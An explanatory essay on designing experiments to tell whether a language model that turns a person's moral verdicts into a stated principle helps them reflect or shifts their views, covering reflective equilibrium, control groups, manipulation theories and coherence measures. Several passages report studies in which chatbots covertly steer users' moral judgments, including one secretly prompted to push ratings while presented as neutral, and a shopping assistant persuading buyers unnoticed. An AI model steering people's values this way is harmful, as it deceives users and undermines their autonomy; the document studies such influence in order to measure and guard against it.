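# How experiments can tell whether AI helps people reflect on their moral views or changes those views

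## How a person is shown a principle drawn from their own judgments

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can take a person's verdicts on a set of moral cases and write a general rule that seems to lie behind them. The person can then keep, reword or reject the rule, and may go back and change some of the verdicts. Researchers have built several systems that work roughly like this, some to fit AI systems to an individual's values and some to help people think. Someone who revises their verdicts after reading such a rule may understand their own view better, or may have picked up a view from the model instead. The two can look the same from outside, so telling them apart takes an experiment with comparison groups and measures that would give different results depending on which had happened.

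### The feedback loop

Ana, an invented participant, reads 20 short cases. In each, two patients need a hospital treatment, but there is only enough for one, and she says who should get it. Her verdict on a single case is a *case judgment*. Real participants did very similar work in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), where interviewees imagined sitting on a hospital committee and chose between kidney patients, explaining their reasons as they went.

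A language model, the *extracting model*, then receives the 20 cases with Ana's answers and writes an *induced principle*, "treat the patient who would lose the most years of life." Anyone can check the principle's fit by applying it to each case and counting how often the result matches Ana's answer. It matches in 14 of the 20 cases, while choosing at random would match in about 10. *PolicyCraft* (2024), a tool for groups that write their own policies, includes a similar step. A user marks some cases as allowed and others as disallowed, a language model writes a policy to match, and the user gives instructions for refining it.

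Several rules can fit Ana's twenty answers about equally well. The patient with the most years to lose is usually also the younger one, so "treat the younger patient" might fit 14 cases too, and a rule about the chance of recovery might fit 13. Her judgments exclude some rules, but the model chooses among the rest, and any bias it has toward one rule affects that choice.

Ana reads the principle. She could reject it. She could also edit it, for example by adding "unless the other patient has waited much longer", and this might improve the fit without her changing any judgments. She accepts it as written and goes back over her cases. She changes four of the six judgments that the principle didn't fit. It now fits 18 of her 20 judgments, and 16 of the 20 are unchanged.

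### Reflective equilibrium

The practice of adjusting rules and judgments to fit each other is much older than language models. Nelson Goodman described it for logic in the 1950s, writing that people drop a rule when it allows an inference they cannot accept, and drop an inference when it breaks a rule they are unwilling to give up. John Rawls took the idea into moral philosophy in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) under the name *reflective equilibrium*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes the method as the mutual adjustment of principles and judgments in light of relevant argument and theory. Equilibrium is reached when the two agree or, according to an earlier entry in the same encyclopedia, when the person is no longer inclined to revise.

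Rawls wanted the process to use only *considered judgments*, the ones people make when they are well informed, calm and have nothing to gain, and he thought people could discard those they made with hesitation. If Ana was unsure of the four judgments she changed, she looks to have done just that, but if she was sure of them, something stronger than doubt led her to change them. To find out which, an experimenter has to ask how confident she is before she sees the principle, because afterwards her answer may also reflect the principle.

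Rawls and later Norman Daniels also distinguished narrow from wide equilibrium. In the narrow kind, a person finds principles that match their initial judgments and smooths out a few irregularities. This much of Rawls's method corresponds to Goodman's, according to another encyclopedia article titled *Reflective Equilibrium*. The wide kind also requires considering rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and background theories about such things as what a person is. Daniels added that the background theories should support a principle for reasons partly independent of how well it matches the judgments it came from. Philosophers have mostly left the method informal, though *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) presents a formal model of it.

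Ana's loop is narrow by this standard. She saw one principle, with no rivals and no arguments, and its only support was that a model had written it to match her answers. The fact that she didn't come up with it herself is no objection on its own, since philosophers often present their own principles to readers and hope the readers will adjust their views. But those readers know whose principle it is, whereas Ana has been told that this one is hers.

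The philosophical method also sets no limit on how many judgments a person may change. Rawls allowed that a person's sense of justice "may or may not undergo a radical shift" in the process, so changing four judgments, or even twelve, is compatible with honest reflection.

### Three explanations for Ana's four changes

The most favorable interpretation is that Ana cared about lost years of life all along, and the model's principle made that view explicit. On this interpretation, she made mistakes in four cases because she misread an age, was getting tired, or was distracted by a vivid detail, and seeing the principle let her notice and correct them.

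The principle may instead have brought in the model's view. If researchers had the extracting model judge the same 20 cases itself, its answers would form their own pattern, the *model's lean*. Suppose the model mostly favours the patient with the most years to lose. When several rules fit Ana's judgments about equally well, it may tend to write the one that favours that patient. In the cases that did not fit the rule, Ana had perhaps been favouring people who had waited longest, or parents of small children. Because the rule is tidy and is presented as hers, she lets those concerns go.

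There is some evidence that models skew their descriptions of people's values. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people chat with a chatbot for about a month, then had a model fill in a standard values questionnaire on each person's behalf. The model's answers agreed moderately with the participants' own, but it overestimated how much people valued self-direction and underestimated how much they valued tradition. Errors like these skew the descriptions of different people in the same direction, which random errors would not do.

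Finally, Ana might have changed her answers even without seeing the principle. People do not always judge the same case the same way twice, which is why *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) and *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) gave participants the same kidney cases over repeated sessions. But random inconsistency is a poor explanation for Ana's changes. If she had flipped four of her 20 answers at random, the chance that all four would be among the six that didn't fit the principle is 15 in 4,845, or about 0.3%. Even without the principle, however, her changes might not have been random. Reviewing the cases may help people catch slips, and judging 20 cases may push anyone toward a simple pattern.

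### What a before-and-after comparison leaves open

All three explanations predict the same record of 14 judgments that fit the principle, then four changes, then 18 that fit, so we can't tell from the record which is right. Recruiting a thousand people like Ana would give a precise estimate of the average rise, but it would not help identify its cause.

Asking Ana whether the principle was already hers would probably not help much. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes a chatbot whose prompt called it a dialogue coach "with neutral position" but also told it to push the user's moral rating of an event up if it started low and down if it started high. According to the summary in *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), five-minute chats with this persuasive chatbot shifted people's judgments and chats with a neutral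 one did not, yet participants found the two about equally likable and convincing. The people who were steered did not seem to notice, so Ana could sincerely say the principle was hers from the start even if an AI had steered her to it.

What is missing is a view of Ana without the principle. Nobody can have that for Ana herself, since she cannot both see it and not see it. A *control group* supplies it on average. Suppose 200 people judge the 20 cases, and a random draw sends half of them to see their induced principle while the other half look over their cases again for the same length of time. The extracting model writes a principle for everyone, but the experimenters keep the control group's principles out of sight and use them only for scoring. They then compute:

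effect of showing the principle = (fit after − fit before, with principle) − (fit after − fit before, control)

Suppose both groups start at an average of 14. The group that sees the principle rises to 18, and the control group rises to 15.5. The effect of seeing the principle is then 4 − 1.5, or 2.5 judgments per person. The other 1.5 would have changed without it.

Because a random draw decides who sees a principle, subtracting one group's result from the other's estimates the effect of seeing it. If participants chose whether to see a principle, people who like rules would choose it more often, and they might make their answers more consistent without any prompting. A random draw makes the groups alike on average in how much they like rules and in every other trait, including those nobody measured, though small groups can still differ by chance.

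An experiment of this form by Rahman and colleagues suggests that we should not assume a neutral model has no effect. They randomly assigned 200 US adults to talk through someone else's dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, or to read a fixed AI-written text about it. They prompted the models not to recommend a decision or argue for any value. Everyone filled in a values questionnaire before the conversation or reading, right after it, and again after a further task without AI. Right after the conversation, all three chatbot groups had shifted from their starting point toward personal over social values, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale relative to the reading group. After the further task, the difference had almost disappeared.

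A model with no assigned side still moved people in a common direction, though only briefly. The control group also read AI-written text, so subtracting that group's shift isolates the effect of conversation. This removes any shift caused by the text itself, so the full effect of contact with a model could be larger or smaller than the reported figures.

For Ana, a control group that only rereads its cases addresses the possibility that she would have changed her judgments anyway. It can't show whether the principle uncovered her view or replaced it, because in both cases seeing the principle caused the change, and either explanation could account for all 2.5 judgments. To tell which happened, researchers have to vary what the principle says, or which model wrote it, and keep the rest the same.

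### Systems that already do this, and what their evaluations compared

The existing study most similar to Ana's loop is *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), which aimed to build a program that could score an AI agent's behaviour by one person's standards. In the main study, 21 participants watched a simulated agent gather apples on a small grid shared with other agents, and explained whether it was acting respectfully in a few clips. A language model then guessed which features drove their verdicts, such as whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, and suggested others to consider, such as whether it picked up garbage. Participants responded to the guess and could go back and explain the clips again, which seven of them did. In a second study, nine people did the same with dilemmas about self-driving cars, and one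 went back to explain them again.

After the dialogue, everyone labelled 50 new scenarios. Blair and colleagues compared two predictors of those labels, one that used the whole dialogue and one that used only the answers given before the model offered its guess. The predictor that used the whole dialogue scored higher, with 68% versus 59% in the apple study and 65% versus 53% in the car study. They concluded that structured reflection helps.

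Perhaps it does, but both predictors drew on the same people, who all labelled the scenarios after the dialogue. If the model's suggestions had changed what a participant meant by respect, the later labels would follow the new meaning, and the predictor that had read those suggestions would do better as a result. Several participants did say in interviews that the model's guesses and alternatives led them to revise their definitions. Two said the suggestions helped them narrow things down, which sounds like making a view explicit, and two others said they came to think about respect in ways that had not occurred to them. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), a later version of the work, argues that reflection improves how people communicate their preferences even when those preferences don't change, and points to the car study, where hardly anyone went back.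 This supports the view that reflection helped people express what they already thought, but the evidence comes from nine people, and the interval for the gain runs from 4 to 27 points. Comparison with a group that labelled the same scenarios without the dialogue would have shown whether the dialogue changed the labels.

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes a larger study, in which GPT-4 interviewed 500 Americans, a sample representative by age, sex and political affiliation. It asked them how a chatbot should answer a hard question, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, and what they pay attention to when making such choices. GPT-4 condensed each participant's answers into a "values card", which the participant could edit until satisfied with it. Participants then read model-written stories about people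 who moved from one value to another and said whether each person had become wiser. Their votes link the cards into a "moral graph".

For comparison, the researchers ran two deliberations with equivalent samples on pol.is, a platform where people submit statements and vote on each other's, then surveyed everyone. The moral graph scored higher on all the relevant questions, and 89.1% of its participants felt well represented. But the two procedures differ in almost every respect, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reading one's own values in a model's words. The survey also measured how people felt about the process, and someone whom GPT-4 had talked into a new value would presumably also report that the card expressed what they care about. Klingefjord and colleagues concede that the stories are open to model bias and that they do not know how far a convincing story can sway people.

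Yun and colleagues instead showed each participant, at the end of the study, two unlabeled charts of the participant's values, one based on the participant's own questionnaire answers and one based on the model's. Fifteen of the 20 participants preferred the chart based on their own answers. This is a useful check on whether a description of someone's values fits that person, and researchers could use it with the other systems. It doesn't test influence, though, because that requires comparing two groups of people rather than two charts for one person.

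Researchers can set up such groups without much trouble. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), some participants spent seven minutes before a group discussion talking about a policy with a chatbot instructed to stay neutral. Others answered written questions that mirrored the chatbot's task, and a third group watched an unrelated video. Comparing the chatbot group with the writing group shows what the AI adds to reflection, and comparing the writing group with the video group shows what reflection does by itself. The chatbot asked questions but did not show participants a rule drawn from their own verdicts, so testing a case like Ana's would require a fourth group that was shown such a rule.

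## What counts as helping someone reflect and what counts as influencing them

If researchers swap the model that writes Ana's principle, she may revise her judgments differently. Whether that counts against the tool depends on what the researchers mean by help. *Reflective aid* helps a person work out or repair their views by their own standards. *Model influence* is change in a person's views that depends on the model's lean rather than on their own commitments. A single principle could do both. It might make Ana notice that she had misread a patient's age in two cases, and draw her toward counting years of life in two others, where she used to care about something else.

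Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) made a similar distinction in *Who's in Charge?*, which analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude. They call a value judgment inauthentic when it doesn't fit the person's own values. Their example is someone who thinks a forest matters until a chatbot pressures them, without their noticing, into ranking economic needs above it. A change of behaviour alone doesn't count as inauthentic. Because a transcript seldom shows what someone valued before the chat, they mostly rated whether a conversation had the *potential* to distort a person's values. Experimenters, however, can record people's judgments before a model gets involved.

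### Influence and manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts of manipulation into three rough groups, which describe it as bypassing a person's reasoning, tricking the person into a faulty belief or emotion, or applying pressure. Ana's case partly fits the first two. On one influential view, manipulation is influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Ana knows that a model wrote the principle, but she doesn't know that other rules fit her answers about as well, and she has no easy way to find out. She may also come to believe, falsely, that this is *the* rule behind her judgments. She faces little pressure, unless she finds it embarrassing to disagree with a rule that is supposedly hers.

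Some accounts of manipulation also require an intention to lead the person astray, and perhaps nobody intended to change Ana's view. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) argues that as AI systems become more autonomous, we need a concept of manipulation that doesn't depend on what the designer intended. The philosopher Michael Klenk, whose view the encyclopedia discusses, considers manipulators negligent because they influence people without caring whether their method reveals any reasons. By that standard, a company could manipulate Ana by selling the tool without checking whether it nudges everyone toward the same rule.

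Model influence is broader than manipulation and easier to test, because an experimenter can measure how much Ana's answers depend on the model without deciding whether anyone wronged her.

### Four criteria and what an experiment could observe

If the feedback only brings out what Ana already thinks, it should make little difference which model provides it. Researchers could test this by giving the same judgments to two models with different leanings, then comparing people who read one model's principles with people who read the other's.

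*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a related experiment. GPT-4o was prompted to reason either as a deontologist, who holds that some rules bind whatever the consequences, or as a utilitarian, who favours whatever does the most good overall. The 124 participants judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed the dilemmas with one of the two models and judged them again. Those who talked with the deontological model became more deontological, those who talked with the utilitarian model became more utilitarian, and neither group moved on the other scale. Two weeks later the groups still differed by 0.53 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.73 in utilitarian inclination. So changing the model can change the outcome, at least when the model is instructed to reason from one moral theory. A model that only summarises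 a person's judgments might have a much smaller effect.

The change should also come through reasons that Ana can assess. Claudia Mills, another philosopher in the encyclopedia's survey, writes that manipulators will use a bad reason as readily as a good one if it works. To test whether the quality of the reasons matters, researchers could give some participants the principle with a sound argument and others the same principle with an argument that contains a planted mistake, such as a conclusion that doesn't follow. If both groups change equally many judgments, the quality of the argument made no difference, and something else changed their minds, perhaps the model's fluency. Researchers could also ask each person to describe a case where the principle gives the wrong answer, which is hard to do without having thought about it. Asking people why they changed provides weaker evidence, since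 they may give good reasons for a change that had another cause.

Another requirement is that Ana still stands by the change after learning how it came about. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) connects this idea to the philosopher Ben Colburn, who argues that changing what people want by hidden means interferes with their autonomy, because they can't correctly understand why they want it. On this view, learning and deliberately working on one's character don't interfere with autonomy. To apply the requirement, researchers would tell participants which way the model leans and that other rules fit their answers equally well, then let them revise once more.

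There is evidence on the effects of such disclosures, but it comes from shopping and politics. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), only 22.3% of people who chatted with a persuasive shopping assistant reported noticing any bias. After a full debriefing described the experiment as a study of AI-driven manipulation, sales fell by 5.0 percentage points among people whose chats had carried an explicit label, and by almost the same amount among those whose chats had none. Most buyers seem to have kept what they had chosen, perhaps because they liked it or just because it was easier to leave things alone.

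Disclosure can also make people too wary. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) compared two notices about a campaign's chatbot, one of which added that the chatbot was trying to persuade and how. The addition reduced persuasion by 6.83 points. Some of that reduction may be healthy scepticism, but people who distrust a source may discount its good arguments along with its bad ones. A fair test would therefore give an equally frank disclosure to people who received help that nobody disputes, such as a note that they had misread an age, and see how many of them also change back. Even then, endorsement alone is weak evidence, because people may also endorse feedback that was never about them.

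Finally, Ana's revised view might be the one she would have reached alone with more time. Nobody can observe this for Ana, but researchers could let one group reflect for several days without a model and compare its judgments with those of people who spent an hour with a principle. It is hard to decide how much reflection is enough. In Rawls's ideal, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person considers every set of principles they might plausibly adopt, "together with all relevant philosophical arguments for them," which is more than any participant will finish. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* lists a related obstacle to measuring manipulation, which is that researchers would have to estimate how someone's preferences would have developed naturally. People who reflect alone for a week also talk to friends, read the news and get bored, and it isn't obvious which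 of these belong in the comparison.

### Hard cases

*A sound argument that the person had missed.* Before seeing any principle, Ana told the researchers that a disability should never count against a patient. The model points out that some disabilities shorten life, so a rule that favours the patient with the most years to lose will sometimes count a disability against someone. Ana hadn't noticed this. She drops the rule and changes seven judgments.

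The model's argument looks like an aid to reflection because it appeals to something she already believed and she can check it. She might not have thought of it in a week of reflection, and another model might never have raised it, so the result depends on which model she got. But requiring that she could have found the argument herself would penalise a model for offering useful arguments that she might have missed.

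*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a benchmark for how well AI assistants support human agency, deducts points when a model volunteers counterarguments to steer a user away from a stated value. It also deducts points when a model leaves a user's factual mistake uncorrected. Ana's case involves both a fact and a value, and she has stated two values that conflict, so any argument that supports one steers her away from the other. An experiment could distinguish helping from steering by giving the argument to everyone, including people who never said that disability shouldn't count. If it changes their views as much as it changes the views of people like Ana, its effect probably doesn't depend on that commitment.

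*A prejudice restated as a principle.* Ben, another invented participant, tends to pass over patients who don't speak the local language. The model writes that he favours "patients who are best placed to follow their treatment." He likes the sound of this and changes two more judgments to match it. Ben could meet three of the criteria, since a second model might flatter him in the same way, he might still endorse the rule after a full disclosure, and a week alone might only have made him surer of it. He is likely to fail the one about reasons, because nobody has shown him that speaking the language predicts how well patients follow a treatment. Researchers could put the rule to him plainly, as "give priority to patients who speak the local language." If he rejects it, the flattering wording was hiding a conflict between his judgments and his own standards.

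Asking Ben how satisfied he is would not show whether the AI helped him reflect or influenced him. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions.

But Ben might accept the plain version too. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath raise this kind of problem in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010), where they imagine someone whose considered judgments include that people are morally required to kill at random now and then. That person could follow Rawls's method without a mistake and reach a coherent view that is still unreasonable, because it started from an unreasonable judgment. If they are right, a model could help Ben reflect by his own standards and he could still end up with a view that nobody should hold.

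One response is to set stricter conditions for reflective equilibrium. Baumberger and Brun require that a position stay stable under pressure from both a person's initial commitments and what they want from a theory, and that enough of the resulting commitments be credible for reasons other than fitting together. Others would screen the initial judgments more strictly, though *Reflective equilibrium is enough* argues against selecting them in advance. These conditions give an experimenter little to measure. Participants can report how confident they are in a judgment, but Ben may be very confident whether or not his view is credible. Its credibility is a moral question, which a trial won't have answered by finding that AI helped people reflect.

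A neutral question can lead to a large change in someone's judgments. Suppose a model asks Ana, "Why does waiting time matter to you?" She thinks about it for a few minutes and changes nine of her 20 judgments. The size of the change is little help in deciding whether the model influenced her or helped her reflect. She supplied the reasons herself, and the question didn't recommend anything.

Yet a question directs attention even when it takes no side. The encyclopedia's article on manipulation makes a similar point about nutrition labels, which may be accurate and still lead people to choose food for health rather than taste. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* describes an older finding that shows how large such effects can be. When researchers asked people to choose between two highway safety programmes, 67% chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people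 saw the same programmes with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. Both questions look neutral. To check Ana's case, researchers could randomly assign people a question about waiting time, age or chance of recovery. If each group gives more weight to whatever its question mentioned, the choice of question is influencing them.

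Ana might read a statement from one model that she favours the patient with the most years to lose, or a statement from another that she favours the younger patient. She could give good reasons for accepting either statement, revise her judgments until they are consistent, and endorse the result after a full disclosure, but the result would depend on which statement she read. People disagree most sharply about this case because a simple argument seems to show that the models are influencing Ana rather than helping her reflect.

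### The argument from swapping models

1. If changing the model changes the outcome, the outcome reflects the model.
2. If the outcome reflects the model, it is not the person's own.
3. Feedback aids reflection only if the outcome is the person's own.
4. So if changing the model changes the outcome, the feedback did not aid reflection.

The conclusion follows from the three premises, so rejecting it means rejecting at least one of them, and each is open to doubt.

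A language model can write different principles on two attempts with the same answers, so a changed outcome doesn't necessarily reflect which model was used. The results from two models may differ no more than the results from two attempts by the same model, and that kind of variation reflects chance rather than anyone's leanings.

Ana's commitments may also permit several equilibria. Each of the two rules fits 14 of her 20 judgments. Suppose the rules give the same answer in 16 cases, 12 of which match Ana's verdict, and that she sided with each rule twice in the four cases where they disagree. Revising her judgments to fit either rule would then take six changes and keep the other 14. She would end up consistent either way, but the two resulting views would disagree about four cases. Nothing in her original answers favours one view over the other, so a coin toss could have decided which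 one she reached, and we wouldn't say that her view reflected the toss.

A consistent direction of change would support the premise. If many people read principles from a model that leans toward years of life, and they end up closer to that lean than similar people who read another model's principles, then chance and the variety of equilibria are both poor explanations. Ana's results alone could never show such a pattern, but Lyu and colleagues found one, with each group moving toward its own model's principles.

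If a company trained a model to prefer certain moral rules, the fact that the model had to pick some rule would be no excuse. People defend nudges, small changes in how someone presents a choice, in a similar way, by pointing out that a cafeteria has to put some food at eye level. The encyclopedia's counterexample is a crowded subway car, where passengers can't help bumping into each other, but that doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door. Even if the company had no such plan, the tool could show Ana both rules and let her choose.

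The claim that whatever reflects the model isn't the person's own has more serious problems. Good teachers influence their students, and someone who studies ethics with one professor may leave with views that another professor's students don't share. We don't usually conclude that those views belong to the professor. The encyclopedia describes a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that later makes her better at critical self-reflection. Perhaps the manipulation undermines her autonomy for a while but strengthens it overall. The comparison with teachers doesn't show that every model's influence is acceptable, though. Ana sees only one rule with her name on it, whereas students can argue back and usually meet other teachers who disagree.

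Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, describes a puzzle that makes the premise look too strong. If a person's new values follow from their old ones, the person is only working out what they already valued. If the new values don't follow, the person has changed but didn't bring about the change. So it seems nobody can make a new value their own. Callard answers that the steps a person takes to acquire a value can depend on that value, even while they are still growing into it. This could cover a person who asks a model to help them care more about fairness. It fits Ana less well, because she expected only a description of herself.

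The premise also assumes that Ana had a view of her own for the model to displace. Research on *constructed preferences* suggests that people sometimes don't have one. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people in a Las Vegas casino pairs of bets. In one pair, the safe bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and otherwise lost 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and otherwise lost 5. People chose the two about equally often. But when they had to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safe bet set a higher price on the long shot. Slovic concludes that people often construct a preference while answering, and that the method of asking helps shape it.

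If Ana had no settled view about years of life beforehand, whether a view is "her own" has to depend on how she formed it. Slovic reports the philosopher Douglas MacLean's argument that doctors who inform patients about their options are helping to construct the patients' preferences, and should do this consciously while avoiding domination. He adds that quite different justifications may be equally legitimate if people derive them thoughtfully, which would allow Ana to end up with either rule. Lichtenstein and Slovic are less reassuring in a later book, also titled *The Construction of Preference*, because people construct their preferences from whatever cues are available, and some of those cues lead them astray.

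Not all moral judgments seem this unsettled. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, people rated the events they discussed with the neutral chatbot an average of 5.40 on a nine-point immorality scale both before and after the chat, and 5.37 two weeks later. Individual ratings could have moved in opposite directions without changing the average, but these people don't seem to have been inventing their answers from scratch each time. Ana most plausibly constructed her judgments in the cases she found difficult, so an experimenter can record her confidence in each case beforehand and check whether the model mostly affected the difficult ones.

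Treating every model-dependent change as damage would also count helpful changes as damage. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should not cause illegitimate changes in people's values and should not prevent legitimate ones. A tool that only repeated Ana's judgments back to her would avoid influencing her but would not help her.

The remaining premise is that feedback aids reflection only if the outcome is the person's own. This treats the outcome as all Ana's or not hers at all, although she has revised several judgments and may have done so for different reasons. Each rule requires six changes. Four are the same whichever rule she reads, and the other two depend on the model. The four shared changes could result from aid even if the other two result from influence, but the argument doesn't allow for this. Agreement between models doesn't guarantee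 aid, however. If both models favor younger patients, perhaps because they learned from much the same text, they could lead Ana to make the same four changes, and swapping one model for the other would not reveal their influence.

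## Measures of coherence and how each can mislead

Ana's fit rose from 14 to 18. Most people would probably look for a rise like this to show that a tool makes someone's views more coherent, but it is very easy to produce. Anyone who agrees to follow a rule will fit it better afterwards, wherever the rule came from. The other measures researchers might use have different weaknesses, so a trial can use several and check each against the rest.

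### Fit and retention

Written as a share of a person's judgments, *fit* is:

fit = judgments that match the principle ÷ all judgments

Ana's fit rises from 14 of 20 judgments (70%) to 18 of 20 (90%). Someone other than Ana should apply the principle, because vague wording can make fit meaningless. "Treat the patient with the stronger claim" would match all 20 of her judgments if she decided for herself whose claim was stronger. A rule with six exceptions, one for each case it got wrong, would also fit perfectly but explain nothing about those six cases.

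*Retention* is the share of her initial judgments that survive the revision:

retention = initial judgments that she keeps ÷ all initial judgments

Ana keeps 16 of her 20 initial judgments, or 80%. Suppose researchers had instead given her a *mismatched principle*, one the model wrote for another participant, and told her it was hers. It fits only 9 of her initial judgments, about as many as expected by chance. If she accepts it and revises her judgments until it fits 18, she finishes with the same 90% fit. But each changed judgment adds at most one match, so she must have changed at least nine and kept at most 11 of the 20, or 55%.

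The two measures together also show which way her changes went. Some changes bring a judgment into line with the principle and others take it out of line, and the numbers of each follow from two equations:

changes toward the principle − changes away from it = matches after − matches before

changes toward the principle + changes away from it = judgments changed

All four of Ana's changes moved her toward the principle. If she had changed ten judgments and still finished at 18, seven changes would have moved her toward it and three away, which would look more like rethinking the cases than applying a rule.

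When every change goes toward the principle, though, retention can be calculated from the two fit scores, so the low retention under the mismatched principle adds no information. Nobody can work out in advance whether Ana would go all the way to 18 with a stranger's rule or stop after three changes because she kept finding the rule's answers unacceptable.

Retention can be high without any reflection. A participant who clicks through the second round without reading will keep all their earlier answers, and one who remembers those answers may keep them to appear consistent.

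### A formula for weighing fit against retention

Beisbart, Betz and Brun's formal model of reflective equilibrium puts these considerations into one score. In the version that Beisbart and colleagues describe, a person has *commitments*, the sentences they accept about a topic, and a *theory*, a consistent set of principles. *Account* is how closely the theory's implications match the commitments. *Systematicity* is higher when a few principles imply a lot. *Faithfulness* is how well the current commitments respect the initial ones. The score is a weighted sum:

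Z = α<sub>A</sub> × account + α<sub>S</sub> × systematicity + α<sub>F</sub> × faithfulness

The three weights add up to 1. Account and faithfulness both equal 1 − x², where x is the share of mismatches, so each additional mismatch lowers the score more than the one before. A single principle has a systematicity of 1 whatever its content.

For Ana, we can treat her 20 judgments as the whole topic. Her own principle starts with six mismatches, so account is 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. After the revision there are two mismatches, so account is 0.99. She has changed four judgments, so faithfulness is 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. The totals below weight account at 0.35, systematicity at 0.55 and faithfulness at 0.10, as Beisbart and colleagues do in their examples.

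| | Ana's own principle | Mismatched principle |
|---|---|---|
| Fit before and after | 14, then 18 | 9, then 18 |
| Judgments kept | 16 | 11 |
| Account before and after | 0.91, then 0.99 | 0.70, then 0.99 |
| Faithfulness after | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Z before and after | 0.969, then 0.993 | 0.894, then 0.976 |

The stranger's mismatched principle produces the larger gain in coherence, 0.082 against 0.024 for Ana's own, because it starts from a lower score. A trial that reported only gains would therefore rank the stranger's principle above Ana's. The stranger's principle also reaches a final score of 0.976, which is higher than the 0.969 Ana would get by keeping her own principle and changing none of her judgments.

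That last result depends on faithfulness having a low weight. If weight is shifted from systematicity to faithfulness until faithfulness exceeds about 0.14, leaving her judgments alone scores higher than rewriting nine of them to fit a stranger's rule. With no weight on faithfulness, the two revised positions tie, so the score can't distinguish a person who tidied up her view from one who replaced it.

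The weight also affects how many judgments a person should change. With the weights from the examples and the principle held fixed, Z is highest if Ana changes five judgments to suit her own principle, or nine to suit the mismatched one. So a participant who accepted the mismatched principle and followed the formula exactly would end with a fit of 18. If faithfulness counted as much as account, Ana should change only three judgments for her own principle and five or six for the mismatched one, which would leave the mismatched principle's fit at 14 or 15.

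The formal model has a safeguard that Ana lacks. The person in it first searches all the available theories for the one that scores best with their current commitments, then adjusts the commitments, and repeats both steps until neither changes anything. This search would pass over a rule that fits nine judgments if another fits 14. Ana sees only one rule and adjusts her commitments without searching for alternatives.

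Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether reflective equilibrium requires particular weights, whether the right weights vary with the topic, or whether each person may choose them. They give two reasons for counting faithfulness at all. Initial commitments may have some credibility of their own, and they settle what the topic is, so a person who moves too far from them has changed the subject. Faithfulness is also the only part of the score that refers to what the person thought beforehand, which is a more basic reason to count it in an experiment on whether the final view is the person's own. A position that someone else supplied could score perfectly on the other two parts. Since no theory fixes the weight, researchers would do better to report results for a range of weights than to choose one and defend it.

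### When high retention preserves error

Richard Brandt objected that reflective equilibrium is too conservative, and Beisbart and colleagues reply that this depends on the weights. The objection also applies to retention. Ben, who tends to pass over patients who don't speak the local language, could score 100% by keeping all 20 of his judgments. If Ana's four changes corrected misread ages, 80% was her best possible result, and a tool that left her at 100% would have left those mistakes uncorrected.

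So more retention is not always better, and it matters which judgments a person gives up. The formal model doesn't distinguish firm commitments from weak ones, though its authors say that adding this would be straightforward. An experimenter can do something similar by asking for a confidence rating from 1 to 5 with each judgment, before anyone sees a principle:

weighted retention = confidence ratings of kept judgments, added up ÷ all confidence ratings, added up

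Suppose the 16 judgments Ana kept have an average rating of 4, for a total of 64. If she gave each of the four she changed a 1, her weighted retention is 64/68, or 94%. If she gave each of them a 5, it is 64/84, or 76%. Her plain retention is 80% either way, but in the second case she changed the judgments she was surest of.

Misreadings are easier to identify directly. If researchers ask after each case which patient was older, they can tell when a participant misread the case and count a later correction as a repair instead of a loss.

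None of this deals with Ben, whose prejudice may be both confident and his own, so researchers shouldn't describe high retention as success.

### Consistency across cases

Fit and retention both concern the 20 cases that the model used to write the principle. *Fresh cases*, which neither the model nor the participant saw before the principle appeared, allow a test that doesn't mention the principle.

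Before the experiment starts, Ana ticks the features that she thinks should never matter, such as a patient's job. Researchers then write pairs of fresh cases that differ only in such a feature. In one case the younger patient is a teacher, and in its partner, several screens later, the same patient sells cars. *Matched-pair consistency* is:

matched-pair consistency = pairs that receive the same verdict twice ÷ all pairs

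The cases are new, so there is no earlier score to subtract and the scores have to be compared with a control group's. If people who saw a principle give the same verdict in 9 of 10 pairs on average, and people who only reread their cases do so in 7 of 10, the difference is 20 percentage points.

This seems closer to what we want, because Ana herself chose the standard. But following a rule more steadily can produce the whole difference. Suppose someone follows a rule but departs from it at random in a share e of cases. The two verdicts in a pair agree if the person follows the rule both times or departs from it both times, so consistency is (1 − e)² + e². Cutting the departures from 18% to 5% raises consistency from about 70% to about 90%. The calculation is the same whatever the rule is, so a participant who always chooses the patient on the left would score 100%.

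Researchers can catch some of this by adding other pairs. If Ana says that the chance of recovery matters a great deal, they can add pairs in which only that chance differs, by enough that she would expect her verdict to change. The participant who always chooses the patient on the left will fail all of these. But someone who has sincerely adopted a stranger's sensible rule may still pass both tests.

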